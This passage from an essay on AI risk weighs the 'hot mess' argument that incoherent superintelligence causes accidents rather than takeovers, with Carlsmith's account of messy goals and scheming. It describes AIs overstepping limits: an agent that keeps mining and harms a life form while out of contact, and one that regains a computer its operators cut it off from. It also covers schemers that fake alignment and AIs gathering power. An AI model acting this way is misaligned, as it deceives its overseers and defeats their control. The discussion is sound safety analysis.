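Readable plans are also useful only if someone reads them in time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that is mining the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, when it discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that it might carry on mining, though they think a person might too. The agent's reasons would probably still be in plain English, but its overseers couldn't read them while it was out of contact.

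### Accidents and takeovers

The other arguments mostly assume that a powerful AI might have a consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that it would, and Hägele and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiments.

1. In the usual takeover story, an AI pursues one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does.
2. More intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.
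3. So a superintelligent AI will probably not pursue one goal so consistently.
4. An AI without a consistent goal may cause accidents, but it will not take over the world.
5. So accidents are the more likely danger.

This argument uses "coherence" in two senses. Participants in Sohl-Dickstein's survey judged how well a single utility function explained an entity's behaviour, while Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that comes from variation between attempts. The survey participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that people may judge clever actions incoherent because they don't understand them.

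*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model that makes tiny random errors is very incoherent by the "Hot Mess" paper's experimental measure, while a rock is very coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. The current version of their paper uses "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the third step. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning one that moves from state to state, and systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all such systems. The critic's answer, drafted by Claude, is that systems that produce grammatical English also make up a vanishingly small share, but training does not pick systems at random, and developers are working hard to produce models that can pursue long tasks.

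The fourth step is the weakest. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that it seems to assume that one agent can harm another only if it is more coherent than the other. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggests asking instead how much a system influences its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges the difficulty. He treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the share of it that works towards the same end. If capability rises from 100 to 1,000 units while that share falls from 50% to 20%, effectiveness still rises from 50 to 200.

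Carlsmith's distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness explains how an incoherent system could be dangerous. In the clean kind, a system's goal is separate from its knowledge and planning ability, so changing the goal redirects both. In the messy kind, goal-directed behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and desires that are hard to separate from beliefs and skills. People are at least partly messy, and some seek power very effectively. Carlsmith therefore considers messiness "quite compatible" with worries about power-seeking AIs.

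But messiness may make some dangers less likely. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and works there to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. Similarly, a schemer, an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, might perform worse than an AI that really shares them. A schemer also has to be ready to stop behaving well when good behaviour no longer serves its plans, which may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does.

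An AI could pursue power steadily even if its goals kept changing. Bengio and colleagues note that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal. An AI whose goals changed every week might gather money and computers the whole time, although it would waste some on conflicting projects.

To support its conclusion, the argument would have to show that incoherence makes an AI's efforts fail, not just that it increases with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein recommends measuring effective capability directly. He also proposes treating it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, because that would make the takeover scenario more plausible.

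The argument also leaves out mistakes in the training objective, which Hägele and colleagues themselves expect to produce consistent errors as models become more capable.

### How each property could add to the danger

Suppose operators cut an AI agent off from a computer it was using. If the agent is systematic, meaning that it can recombine what it knows, it may find a way back that nobody anticipated. If its goals are also coherent, it will use the computer for the same purpose next week as today, and copies that share those goals will not undo one another's work. A systematic AI without lasting goals is dangerous mainly because of the goals that people give it. An AI with a coherent goal but only a fixed set of responses may be persistent, but people can stop it more easily by doing something those responses don't cover.

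Either property could also make an AI safer. Researchers can find and change reusable parts, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California, though this helps only if those parts control the behaviour that matters for safety. Coherent goals make it easier to predict what an agent will try to do once people know its goals, and if the goals are good, it is an advantage that they persist.
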